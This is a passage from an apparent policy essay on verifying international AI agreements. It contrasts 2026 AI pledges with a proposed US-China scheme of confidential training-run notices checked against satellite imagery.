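By this standard, most of the AI pledges of 2026 are poor preparation for a treaty. A statement that humans will control major military operations produces no record that a rival could examine. The White House accord could produce such records if its companies published their audits and used the same auditing methods. The repository in the Paris Call could provide similar records of safety tests.

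Scher and colleagues' second stage is closer to the Helsinki model. Each year, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other about their most dangerous systems and the location and size of their data centres. They would also give notice before large training runs. Each could check the other's notices against satellite images of the site and its power supply, and a false notice would serve as a warning before either country had given up anything important. By late November 2026 the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but had not announced any exchange of training notices.
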